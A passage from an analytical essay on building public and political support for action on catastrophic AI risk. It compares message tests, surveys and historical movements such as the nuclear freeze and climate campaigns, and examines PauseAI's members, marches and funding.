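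People who find a message compelling also don't always act on it. In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The jobs message still won the American test, but it scored only 58 in the British trial, where the questions were more directly about action.

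Extinction scored low, but messages about weapons of mass destruction, another catastrophic AI risk, beat those on extinction, inequality and mental health. They did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. *Scream if you want to move slower!*, Transformer's report on a London protest, cites other research by Social Change Lab in which autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. A campaign could therefore talk about thousands or millions of deaths without asking its audience to imagine human extinction.

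Surveys are harder to interpret than the message tests. The Seismic Foundation's 2025 report, *On the Razor's Edge*, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the US, the UK, France, Germany and Poland. It found that 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the report, along with other research, as evidence that the public considers an AI catastrophe unlikely. But secondary accounts of the report conflict on whether fear of losing control has changed. According to one, it fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while Trippenbach and colleagues cite the report as evidence that it has held steady at around 60%.

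Different themes worked best in the British and American tests, but extinction came last in both, even though their methods differed. It is fairly safe to conclude that before September 2026, a short written message about extinction motivated the average adult in either country less than one about a nearer harm.

### Voters and audiences who listened

The contrary evidence comes from face-to-face conversations about the danger. In spring 2026 a volunteer canvassed in New York City for Alex Bores, an AI safety advocate running in a Democratic primary for Congress. The volunteer had canvassed for about 160 hours since 2020 and had never seen voters so interested in an issue. Around 90% of the voters in these conversations stayed to the end, and four to eight conversations an hour seemed persuasive.

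The volunteer's account is weaker support for talking about extinction than it sounds. The volunteer mostly told voters that people could lose control of AI, that AI companies don't understand how it works, and that they are moving too fast. The volunteer expected talk of everybody dying soon to put people off. Some voters may have taken "losing control" to mean that employers and governments would use AI against them. The volunteer also judged who had been persuaded, and the district has many college graduates. Still, the account is some evidence that voters will listen to a stranger talk about concerns with AI beyond jobs and power bills.

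Extinction was the explicit subject of a Harvard book talk on March 11, 2026. Soares presented the argument of the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, put objections to him for about 35 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people, out of about 180 present, who completed a survey both before and after the talk. Respondents were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

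That overstates the change, because people chose among seven ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. The mean rose by only about 6 points, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Newcomers' estimates changed most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

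The survey can't establish much about persuasion, because it had no comparison group and the speaker was a co-author. Respondents may also have felt some pressure to agree with a talk they had just heard. The survey didn't measure whether anyone acted afterwards, and the protest study shows that attitudes and action can change independently. Even in a random sample, nine out of 15 would be an imprecise estimate, since the true share could be anywhere from about a third to more than four fifths.

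The audience selected itself, which is a more serious problem than its size, and a larger audience would not have solved it. These people chose to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and anyone who recoils from the subject probably stayed at home. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll that used the same wording.

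The Harvard survey and the canvasser's account are therefore nearly useless for estimating how the public would react. But they count against the stronger claim by Trippenbach and colleagues that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with existential risk, because some newcomers at Harvard spent an hour hearing about it and left more worried. Nobody knows how common such people are.

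Movements also find their members in self-selected audiences. CAST's *How the People's Emergency Briefing turns environmental concern into civic action* (2026) describes community screenings of a film on the climate and nature crisis in the UK. Most of the audience was extremely worried before the film, and afterwards 87% felt more motivated to act. Each additional screening in a constituency was associated with 17% higher odds that its MP would sign the campaign's call in a given week. The screenings may not be the cause, since places with energetic activists may have both more screenings and more willing MPs. But the result is consistent with a campaign gaining political influence by gathering people who already agree with it.

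### An average can hide a committed minority

The message tests measure average or group responses. But a constituency depends on the few people who respond very strongly, as the small size of most issue publics suggests, and a message with a lower average response can still produce more of them.

Suppose an organization shows 1,000 people a message about jobs and another 1,000 a message about extinction. Everyone then rates their willingness to act from 0 to 10, and only those who answer 10 later volunteer. All the numbers are invented.

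| Message | Most people | The rest | Average | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 990 answer 5 | 10 answer 10 | 5.05 | 10 |
| Extinction | 960 answer 2 | 40 answer 10 | 2.32 | 40 |

The extinction message's average is less than half as high, but it yields four times as many volunteers. If a test reported only averages, the organization would conclude that it should drop the message.

A message about extinction can draw a lower average response than one about jobs and still produce more volunteers, but only if responses to it vary more. Suppose responses to each message follow a bell curve with mean *m* and standard deviation *s* (a measure of how spread out they are), and people volunteer if their response is above a threshold *T*. The share who volunteer depends on (*T* − *m*)/*s*, and a smaller value means more volunteers. If *T* is 9 and the mean is 5 for jobs and 3 for extinction,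 the threshold is 4 points above the jobs mean and 6 points above the extinction mean. Extinction then produces more volunteers only if its responses are more than 1.5 times as spread out. If the spreads are equal, the message with the higher mean produces more volunteers, and this should be the default assumption without evidence to the contrary.

There is a little evidence that the danger of extinction moves some people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues note that early warnings of mortal danger had this effect in the AI safety community, and they infer that the community is unusual. This is what one would expect if a small minority responds very strongly, but it does not show how many more such people remain to be recruited.

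The Seismic Foundation's own research also identifies a group that might include some people who would act on the danger of extinction. The foundation sorted its respondents into 20 segments and looked for those that were both concerned about some aspect of AI and likely to take civic action. One of these is the World Guardians, which it estimates at 31.2 million people across the five countries. They vote, sign petitions and feel that their own jobs are fairly safe, but they are almost twice as likely as average to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations. Their concerns also include AI in warfare, climate change and the loss of human relationships, so they probably would not all join a campaign about extinction. But their worry about future generations fits poorly with the theory that people act only on threats to themselves.

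The reaction of the other 960 people in the example also matters. The organization loses little if the extinction message bores them, but if it makes them think the cause is absurd, a politician may gain more votes by mocking the 40 volunteers than by helping them. An organization could reduce this risk by using different messages for recruits and the general public, or by starting with present harms before moving on to catastrophe.

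Finding out which message produces more committed people would take a different kind of experiment. Signing a petition at the end of an online survey takes almost no effort, and more than a quarter of the British participants did it, far more than any campaign could expect to turn into volunteers. Social Change Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, also planned to count people joining a campaign group, and acknowledged that messages which work in an experiment may fail outside it. The proposal called for eight groups of participants, and if the British trial kept to that number, each group had about 430 people. If the true joining rates were 1% for one message and 2% for another, about four people would join from one group and nine from the other, a gap that chance could easily produce. Researchers would need about 2,300 people per message to detect such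 a difference reliably, and they would have to check some months later who was still turning up.

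## Earlier mass support for preventing future catastrophes

Campaigners have tried before to organize millions of people to prevent future catastrophes. In the US, the nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s had mass support for about four years. Climate campaigns have kept voters and donors for decades, though mostly through parties and groups that also work on other causes. Pandemic preparedness has never gained a mass following, even after COVID-19.

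### The nuclear freeze at its height

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, published a call for the US and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Because both countries would stop, opponents had trouble portraying the idea as surrender. By mid-1982, according to the historian Lawrence Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, the campaign was active in three quarters of congressional districts, and its petitions carried more than 2.3 million signatures. On June 12 a rally in New York drew between 750,000 and a million people, according to the International Disarmament Institute. That fall ten states, with about a third of the national electorate, voted on a freeze, and nine approved it. Five polls in 1983 found average support of 72%, with 20% opposed.

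These votes were advisory, so voters could approve the freeze without giving anything up. In California, where both sides campaigned hard, it won by only 52% to 48%, a much narrower margin than national polls had suggested. The earliest referendum was held in western Massachusetts in November 1980, alongside the presidential election. Maar recounts in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that Ronald Reagan, who promised a military buildup, won 33 of the communities that voted on the freeze, and that 30 of those 33 also approved it. Many people there must have voted for both, apparently agreeing with the freeze but not giving it enough weight to decide their vote for president.

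The psychologist Susan Fiske (1986) reviewed more than 50 studies in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* and found the same gap nationally. Support for a mutual freeze was 77%, but she wrote, "Most people do nothing." People in a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average. Most Americans did not expect to survive a nuclear war, yet they seldom thought about it. The few who acted thought about it often and believed that citizens could prevent it.

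In November 1983, nearly 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about the aftermath of a nuclear war. Researchers ran dozens of studies on its effects. The film made people think more about nuclear war, including people who had only heard the publicity, but this wore off after several weeks. The film did not measurably change which policies they favored.

Membership was small compared with these audiences. SANE, a peace group dating from the 1950s, reached 100,000 members in 1984, according to EBSCO. It merged with the freeze campaign in 1987, and the encyclopedia entry *National Committee For a Sane Nuclear Policy* lists 170,000 members and over 240 local groups for the combined organization. Its members made up roughly one in a thousand American adults. Even counting other peace groups, total membership was a tiny fraction of the 72% who told pollsters they agreed.

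### The 1984 election

Judged by how politicians responded, the freeze campaign was a real constituency. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, later told Wittner that he had seen it as potentially "a serious partisan political threat" in 1984. He led a government group that sent officials around the country to argue against the freeze. All the major Democratic contenders endorsed the freeze, the party put it in its platform, and the campaign's political committee organized thousands of volunteers for the nominee, Walter Mondale.

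The freeze didn't decide the election. Reagan won by about 18 percentage points, so around 9% of all voters would have had to switch to Mondale over the freeze to produce a tie. Maar notes that Mondale failed to make arms control a defining issue, and culture-of-peace.info describes Mondale's position in the televised foreign policy debate as more militaristic than Reagan's.

Reagan had also changed his tone. David Cortright, who led SANE at the time, points out that Reagan met the Soviet foreign minister shortly before the 1984 election and had declared in that year's State of the Union message that nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. Voters who wanted a lower risk of war could now hear both candidates promise it. As Anand and Krosnick's work would suggest, this helps explain why such a popular cause swayed so few voters.

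### Rival accounts of the decline

Maar blames politicians who adopted the freeze's language without its substance. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149, but 15 months of amendments had stretched it from 16 lines to 152, and it was not binding. The following week Congress funded the MX, a new ten-warhead missile. Maar also blames Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars," a proposed missile shield that he announced in March 1983. It let him promise safety from nuclear weapons without a freeze.

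Wittner puts more weight on the lost election and on a rapid drop in media coverage after 1983, and the International Disarmament Institute adds the movement's internal problems. The sociologist David Meyer, in *How to Save the World*, thinks that fatigue explains too little and that mass concern declines when governments appear able to manage the danger, because protest then seems less urgent. By this reasoning, Reagan's return to arms talks would have reduced concern even if the talks had achieved nothing. The Nation's *Remembering June 12* (2007) calls the causes "possibly unknowable."

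The order of events helps narrow down these explanations. Star Wars can't have worked mainly by turning people against the freeze, because support was almost the same in 1983 as in 1982. Members didn't leave right away either. Cortright dates the peak membership of SANE and similar groups to 1986, although EBSCO dates SANE's own peak to 1984. The groups' lobbying also helped cut the MX program from a planned 200 missiles to 50. So public attention faded first, and most of the organizations lasted until relations with the Soviet Union improved.

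After that they shrank quickly. Colwell and Bond (1994), in *American Peace Movement Organizations*, surveyed US peace groups in 1988 and 1992. Median membership fell from 1,500 to 1,000 among the larger groups and from 63 to 45 among the smaller ones. The second survey went only to groups that had answered the first, and any that had since closed could not reply, so the true decline was probably steeper.

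This pattern fits Meyer's account best, but reassurance can't be the whole explanation, because people have since become afraid again without the movement reviving. In 2016, FrameWorks Institute's *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era* reported that nuclear weapons ranked exceptionally low among public concerns. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, 69% of 2,538 US adults said they were concerned about a nuclear war within five years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Yet when activists marched to a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee in August 2023, Meyer could count only a couple of dozen people in their photographs. He argues that antinuclear movements grow when experts and officials who are losing a policy fight turn to the public for help. Many arms control specialists were in that position in the early 1980s.

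Opposition to nuclear weapons has come in waves. An earlier wave helped bring about the 1963 treaty that ended US and Soviet nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The anti-nuclear group SANE survived the years of weaker support that followed. Its successor, Peace Action, still exists, though Sacramento Peace Action (2006), a local chapter, acknowledged that national membership had shrunk since the 1980s.

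### Climate change

Climate change has the longest-lasting constituency of any modern danger whose worst effects lie in the future. Germany's Green party shows it most clearly, because proportional representation lets a minority cause win seats. The party grew out of campaigns against nuclear power and nuclear missiles, and only later became the main home for climate voters. Its share in selected national elections has risen unevenly:

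| 1983 | 1990 (West Germany only) | 1998 | 2009 | 2017 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6% | 4.8% | 6.7% | 10.7% | 8.9% | 14.8% | 11.6% |

In 1990, the year of German reunification, the West German Greens campaigned on the slogan "Everyone is talking about Germany. We're talking about the weather." They lost all their seats. They later recovered as a party with other causes besides climate, so their vote share is an upper limit on the share of voters who chose them because of climate. In the US, where a vote for a small party rarely elects anyone, the Green Party's best presidential result was 2.7% of the vote, in 2000. Most American climate voters work through the Democratic Party instead.

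Donors have followed a similar pattern. Greenpeace, founded in 1971 to protest a nuclear test, has reported around three million financial supporters worldwide. The Sierra Club, an American conservation group founded in 1892, counted about four million members and supporters in 2019. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that it had since lost 60% of them. That still left the club with roughly ten times as many people as SANE and the freeze campaign had at their merger, though "supporters" is a looser category than dues-paying members. 350.org, set up specifically to fight climate change, suspended its US programs in late 2025 after its income dropped.

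All this happened while climate change ranked low in most American polls. In January 2023, it came 17th of 21 issues when Pew asked which should be top priorities for the president and Congress. *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) found that the ranking depends heavily on the question. People rarely named global warming or the environment as the country's most important problem, but these were the most common answers when other respondents were asked for the most serious problem the world would face in the future if nothing were done to stop it. Catastrophic AI risk might also rank higher on that question than on the usual one, though that alone would not make it a voting issue.

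The school strikes of 2019 were the climate movement's largest wave. Greta Thunberg began protesting alone outside the Swedish parliament in August 2018, and 13 months later organizers counted more than six million participants worldwide in one week. The pandemic then made large gatherings impossible for a time, and crowds never returned to that size. In Germany, organizers claimed 1.4 million participants on September 20, 2019, and about 75,000 on a national day of protest five years later.

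The German Greens gained votes during the climate strikes and later lost most of that gain. Their share in European Parliament elections rose from 10.7% in 2014 to 20.5% in 2019, then fell to 11.9% in 2024. Their 11.6% in the 2025 national election was still higher than their 8.9% in 2017, before the strikes. The protests may have created some lasting support, but much less than one would expect from the size of the crowds.

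Visible damage has increased support for climate action less than many campaigners hoped. The share of Americans who told Gallup that they worried a great deal about global warming was 41% in 2007, 25% in 2011 and 45% in 2017. The physical evidence grew throughout that decade, while worry fell and recovered along with the economy and political debate. However, Hazlett and Mildenberger (2020) found that support for costly climate ballot measures rose by 5 to 6 percentage points in California neighborhoods within 5 kilometers of a recent wildfire. The effect faded to almost nothing beyond 15 kilometers. It was also concentrated in Democratic areas, which suggests that fires strengthen an existing constituency more than they create a new one.

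### Pandemic preparedness

The suffering caused by COVID-19 does not seem to have been enough to create a constituency for prevention. Experts had warned of such a pandemic for years, and it killed more than a million Americans. In April 2020, 45% of Americans told Gallup that it was the country's most important problem, but only a few percent did two years later. Attention had faded even faster after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. More than 20% of Americans still named Cuba as the top problem in March 1963, but only 3% did that September.

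In September 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the Biden administration proposed spending $65 billion over about a decade to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress funded little of it. Wealthy backers proposed a California ballot measure to tax incomes above $5 million and spend the money on detecting and preventing pandemics. It qualified for the 2024 ballot, but its sponsors withdrew it before the vote.

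The movements that grew out of the pandemic had aims other than preventing the next one. Bereaved families in the UK campaigned for a public inquiry, which was mostly about what had already gone wrong. In the US, the larger movement opposed lockdowns and mandates, and by the fall of 2021 more than half the states had passed laws limiting public health powers. Governments adopted an international pandemic agreement in May 2025, but it was the work of diplomats and health officials.

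### Comparing the conditions

| Condition | Nuclear freeze | Climate change | Pandemic preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but no attack since 1945 | Heat, fires and floods, increasing slowly | Mass death within the previous few years |
| Simple demand | Both superpowers stop building | Cut emissions, which divides into hundreds of policies | None that people could put on a placard |
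| Named opponent | Reagan and his administration | Fossil fuel companies and their allies | A virus, and officials whom many people already resented |
| Existing organizations | Churches, unions, professional bodies, peace groups | Conservation groups and Green parties | Health agencies and research institutes with few ordinary members |
| Felt progress | Referendum wins, then arms talks | Cheaper clean energy and local victories | Vaccines, which made the problem seem solved |

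Three cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, but they are evidence against relying on visible harm to build mass support. Of the three dangers, the one that had just killed the most people gained the weakest constituency, while the nuclear freeze movement filled Central Park 37 years after the last nuclear attack.

Existing organizations look more important. According to Wittner, all the major US religious bodies except fundamentalist denominations endorsed the freeze, as did 25 national labor unions. Churchgoers could join the campaign through people they already knew. Climate campaigners could rely on conservation groups that had built up members and donors over decades. People who wanted to prevent the next pandemic had no comparable organizations to join.

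A sense of progress can help a movement, but it can also end it. The activists Fiske described needed to believe they could succeed, but according to Meyer, success itself led many supporters to stop participating. Climate campaigners may have avoided this loss of support partly because no single treaty or speech could plausibly settle the problem.

### Where AI risk fits, and where it doesn't

The demand to pause advanced AI is about as simple as the demand for a nuclear freeze, and both rest on the idea that if two rivals stop together, neither falls behind. Opponents of California's freeze measure warned that the Soviet Union would not honor an agreement and that nobody could verify one, and critics of an AI pause now make the same argument about China.

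A movement against AI risk would also have opponents people can name, since a few companies and their well-known chief executives lead AI development. The researchers who resigned from those companies in September 2026 with public warnings resemble the insiders in Meyer's account, who go to the public after losing the argument within their institutions. If he is right, such a split among experts is a better sign of a coming movement than a rise in public fear.

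The comparison with nuclear war is weakest on visible harm. People who feared nuclear war in 1982 had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and nobody disputed that the weapons worked. Many people still doubt that AI could kill everyone, and no past event can settle the argument. A serious AI accident might change that, but COVID-19 suggests that it might not create lasting demand for prevention. People might blame one company, accept a narrow fix, or turn against the officials who responded.

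AI also offers ordinary people practical benefits that missiles never did. Most voters would have given up nothing under a freeze, and New Jersey's 1982 ballot question proposed spending the savings on "human needs and tax reduction." A pause in AI would require people to give up better tools and possible medical advances, which makes it more like giving up cheap fuel. It would also threaten the revenue of private companies with large lobbying budgets. Reagan could change nuclear policy by negotiating over weapons his own government controlled, but a president who wanted to pause AI would first need legal power over the companies that build it.

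How long support must last depends on how soon the danger comes. The nuclear freeze campaign held mass attention for about four years. If the crucial decisions about AI fall within a period that short, as many of those who warn of catastrophe expect, a single surge of public support at the right time could influence them. If the decisions take decades, AI campaigners will need organizations whose members stay after news coverage fades. The climate movement inherited such organizations, while the freeze mostly borrowed them.

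## Members, donors and protesters

The groups that campaign on catastrophic AI risk are only a few years old, and they have nothing like the Sierra Club's membership or the churches and unions that backed the nuclear freeze. A global petition has more than 100,000 signatures, while PauseAI's Australian chapter has seven regular volunteers, and a politician should draw very different conclusions from the two figures.

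### What each kind of support costs

One useful way to compare these counts is by how much time, money or embarrassment each act involves, because people act only if they care enough to accept it. A thousand one-minute emails come from people who cared enough to spend a minute, but perhaps none of them would give up an evening. The table runs roughly from the least demanding act to the most demanding.

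| Kind of support | Cost to the person | What a politician can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a newsletter or joining a chat server | Almost nothing | Very little, because these people never contact the politician |
| Signing a petition | Seconds | Some agreement, but from local voters only if organizers sort the names by district |
| Sending a ready-made email | About a minute | A constituent has heard of the issue, and somebody is running a campaign |
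| Giving a small sum once | A few dollars | Little from one gift, though many gifts can pay for staff |
| Phoning, or writing one's own letter | Minutes to an hour, and some nerve | A constituent knows the subject and may remember the answer |
| Marching | Half a day and the fare | Numbers and some commitment, though the marchers may vote elsewhere |
| Paying membership dues | Money every year | The organization may still exist at the next election |
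| Volunteering regularly | Hours a week for months | These people could knock on doors for or against the politician |

Acts of support can be ranked by how much effort or money they take, but the ranking isn't strict, since a student may find it easier to join a march than to pay a year's dues. The acts that take the most aren't always the ones politicians notice. Emails go straight to a politician's office, whereas a paying member goes unnoticed until the organization spends the money or brings the member to a meeting. Campaign groups therefore have a reason to favor acts that take little effort or money.

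PauseAI has a tool that lets supporters email their representatives in under a minute. Da Rui and Fournes argue that politicians judge such messages by their volume and the effort behind them, more than by how well they are written. But the tool raises the volume by removing most of the effort. Congressional Management Foundation surveys have found that US congressional staff give more weight to personal visits and individually written messages than to form emails. PauseAI France estimates that one recent campaign produced over 1,000 emails, which would be fewer than two for each of the 577 deputies in the National Assembly.

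A few people may still be enough to get a politician's attention where nobody else is writing to them about AI. In the comments on da Rui and Fournes's post, a co-founder of PauseAI Australia recalls a politician's aide claiming that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. In Tasmania, one volunteer's letter led to the offer of a meeting, though a meeting is much less than a vote in parliament.

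### PauseAI's numbers

In mid-2026 da Rui and Fournes reported that PauseAI had more than fifteen national groups and received about 200 volunteer applications a month. It had run on less than $600,000 in total since 2023. The French chapter was the first to support itself, with staff on its own payroll and just over a hundred paying members. These figures exclude PauseAI US, a separate organization.

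PauseAI has used the word "member" loosely. In 2025 it counted over 600 members in 13 countries. In an undated list of achievements, it reports more than 2,000 members of its Discord server and more than 100 volunteers. In early 2026 the UK chapter had about 100 people who turned up fairly reliably when asked, and about 20 who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes. The Australian chapter reported, in a request for travel money on Manifund, that its seven regular volunteers put in about 40 hours a week between them.

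At 200 applications a month, the number of volunteers PauseAI can sustain depends on how long people stay. If a fraction *r* of applicants become regular volunteers and remain for *L* months, their number levels off at 200*rL*. With invented values of 10% and 12 months, PauseAI would have 240 regular volunteers in total. If they stayed for two years instead of one, that number would double with the same number of applications.

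Large pressure groups are thousands of times bigger than PauseAI. The National Rifle Association (NRA), which opposes gun control in the US, claimed about five million members in the late 2010s, or roughly one American in 65. PauseAI France has about one paying member for every 700,000 people in the country. In 2018, the NRA took in about $170 million in dues, nearly 300 times PauseAI's total budget for three years.

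The comparison is harsh on PauseAI, which started in 2023, while the NRA dates from 1871. The NRA also addresses Olson's free-rider problem by offering members magazines, shooting courses and discounts. Some members may have joined for these benefits and care little about politics. PauseAI can offer company and a sense of purpose, but little else that non-members don't also get.

Membership also understates how many people care. France has about 49 million registered voters, so an issue public of 1% would be 490,000 people. If one in a hundred of them joined a group, it would have 4,900 members. PauseAI France has far fewer, which could mean that the issue public is tiny or that the chapter has not yet reached most of it.

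### Petitions, calls and lists of names

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, a petition with more than 100,000 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, organized it. The nuclear freeze petitions had more than 2.3 million signatures from a single country, while the superintelligence statement's signers live in many countries, so a member of Congress can't easily tell how many are local voters. Much of the news coverage focused on famous signers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

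PauseAI US has asked people to take the harder step of calling their representatives. It reports that it has inspired over a thousand calls, 500 of them against proposals to stop states from regulating AI. If all 500 had gone to the Senate, senators would have received an average of five each. PauseAI points to a victory in 2025, when senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill after volunteers and others contacted them. Governors, state attorneys general and child safety groups had also fought the ban, so the callers probably deserve only a small part of the credit.

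ControlAI, a nonprofit that briefs legislators on extinction risk, also helps the public write to them. Its best-known figure is the more than 100 UK parliamentarians who, by December 2025, had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Their support is better evidence for the insider strategy than for a mass constituency, because it does not show how many voters agree with them.

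Humans in Control (HIC) is trying to build that kind of voter base in the US before the 2028 presidential primaries. Vael Gates founded it in January 2026, and in August Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, took over as executive director. By then HIC had begun forming volunteer teams and holding presentations in several states. It acknowledged that it was too early to know whether volunteers would stay and run teams without close help from staff.

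### How many people march

Two people attended PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023 (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). On February 28, 2026, about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Roughly half came with Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns on AI's present harms.

Even the size of that march is uncertain. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reports that organizers put it at up to 500, and a marcher who wrote Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) remembered "thousands." PauseAI gave the lowest of the three figures, which is probably the most accurate because PauseAI had reason to want a bigger one. At the time, PauseAI (2026) quoted its UK director, Joseph Miller, as saying that every protest it held was bigger than the last. That wasn't quite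 true, because its February 2025 protest was smaller than earlier ones. Miller had put less work into organizing it, and turnout tends to rise with organizing effort.

The next big London march, on November 21, 2026, was much larger. About 1,000 people, most of them young, walked from near the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street to demand a pause, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. Two weeks later, Pull the Plug held a separate march with Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest group. Hundreds attended, according to Jordan Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026). Pull the Plug's invitation, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage, but does not mention extinction.

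When the two causes held separate marches, the one about future catastrophe drew more people. This is surprising because extinction came last in the message tests. One pair of marches isn't enough to overturn those tests, particularly as PauseAI's came soon after a wave of news about extinction. But the turnout fits the idea that a message most people find weak can still bring out a committed minority.

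In the comments on da Rui and Fournes's post, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of recruits are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances about AI. If the same were true in London, about 500 of November's marchers would have come mainly out of concern about extinction. The Australian chapter still tries to keep its message to politicians on extinction, so it may be speaking for people who joined for another reason.

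American marches on catastrophic risk have been smaller. *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, a participant's account of a San Francisco march in spring 2026, suggests about 150 people took part. For comparison, Platformer reports that 200 people marched on Virginia's state capital that winter to protest data centers.

A broader American coalition formed in the fall. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners for a protest on October 20, among them HIC, the climate group Sunrise Movement and National Nurses United, a union with more than 200,000 members. It also quotes a warning that AI could kill all humans. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) confirms that activists rallied in San Francisco that day. Partners like these could help AI campaigners as churches helped the nuclear freeze movement.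 But a union can sign on as a partner without many of its nurses leaving work, so the list doesn't show how many people took part.

### How long it would take to reach a million

PauseAI UK imagines a march of one million people that forces the prime minister to respond. Growing to that size from February's 300 marchers would take about 11.7 doublings (log₂ 3,333). At eight months per doubling, that would take 7.8 years, and the march would happen in late 2033. At seven months per doubling, the chapter's own rough estimate, it would happen about a year earlier.

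November's march allows a newer estimate, but it depends heavily on which count of February's march is used. The two marches were about 8.7 months apart, and growing from 1,000 people to a million takes ten more doublings.

| People in February | Doublings by November | Months per doubling | Time from 1,000 to a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 (PauseAI's half) | 2.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 years |
| 300 (PauseAI's count) | 1.7 | 5.0 | 4.2 years |
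| 500 (the higher organizers' count) | 1.0 | 8.7 | 7.3 years |

Two data points can't establish a growth rate, and these estimates also depend on the rate staying constant for years. That is unlikely, because early recruits are the easiest to find and a volunteer group that doubles in size needs twice as many organizers.

Growth may well come in jumps instead. The school climate strikes grew from one protester to a claimed six million in 13 months, which is about 22 doublings, or one every two and a half weeks. No one could have predicted that from the first few protests.

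In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how two groups with almost identical opinions can produce very different crowds. In his example, 100 people differ in how many others must be protesting before they will join. One person will protest alone, another needs one companion, another needs two, and so on up to 99. Each person who joins brings in the next, until all 100 are protesting. But if the second person needs two companions instead of one, the first person protests alone. A pollster could not tell the two groups apart. A small protest today is therefore weak evidence that a protest after some shock would be either small or large.

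The resignations of September 2026, beginning with Jacob Coxon's from the AI company Anthropic, gave AI campaigners a shock of this kind. Foot reported on September 18 that tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign in the preceding days, but gave no source for the figure. Miller told the newspaper that growth had been fairly steady for three years until "suddenly last week it has all completely changed."

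Signing up is one of the least demanding actions in the table. Even if "tens of thousands" means only 20,000 and everyone at the November march came from that group, only 5% of those who signed up marched. Politicians reacted faster than the new supporters did. While PauseAI UK was protesting outside Downing Street that month, Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, told a trade union conference that ministers should "heed the warnings" from the people who build AI.

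### Who pays

A few large donors pay for much of this work. In 2025 PauseAI announced that money from the Future of Life Institute would let it expand, and it advertised four paid positions. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a recommended grant of $200,000 to PauseAI US in May 2026. The institute's wealth comes largely from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency, worth several hundred million dollars, from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. The institute also organized the largest petition, so counting the petition and the two PauseAI organizations as separate signs of public support partly counts one donor's priorities several times.

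Relying on so few funders has already left both PauseAI US and PauseAI within months of running out of money. In late 2024, PauseAI US got nothing in the main grant round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large funder, and had money only until the end of that year. In mid-2026, da Rui and Fournes wrote that PauseAI's money would last until October. They wanted to hire a fundraiser to make sure the organization was "never again one grant away from closing."

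The November march shows that at least PauseAI's UK chapter was still active after October. The global organization had paid all of the chapter's costs, about £100,000 a year, but planned to stop at the end of June. By November the chapter had evidently found other money or was relying on volunteers. Its survival is weak evidence about the global organization's finances, because national chapters now raise their own funds.

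Staff at AI companies are another possible source of money for groups that want to stop what those companies are doing. Accepting their donations may make it harder for a group to criticize the donors' employer, but refusing them leaves fewer people to ask. HIC accepts donations from staff but not from founders or top executives. A prospective donor who commented on da Rui and Fournes's post was looking for groups that would not soon be "inundated with Anthropic money," and thought PauseAI US might qualify because its director objects to people working at Anthropic.

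Small donors would make these groups more independent, and not very many would be needed. Da Rui and Fournes put PauseAI's minimum budget at $300,000 a year, which 2,500 people could cover by giving $10 a month. Their plan for steady growth costs about $1 million, or 8,300 such donors, and their most ambitious plan costs $3.5 million, or about 29,000. If 20,000 people did sign up in September, one in eight would have to give $10 a month to cover the minimum budget.

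## Candidates, endorsements and campaign money in the 2026 US elections

PauseAI ran for three years on less than $600,000. In the first half of 2026, two networks of super PACs spent about 35 times that much on one candidate in a Manhattan primary, one to elect him and the other to stop him. Their donors hoped money would give them the kind of influence over politicians that a mass constituency gets from its votes.

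### Reward, punishment and the rest of Congress

A single-issue group helps elect candidates who share its position and defeat some who don't. Other politicians see the results and adjust their own positions. This effect matters most because no group can afford to campaign for every seat in Congress.

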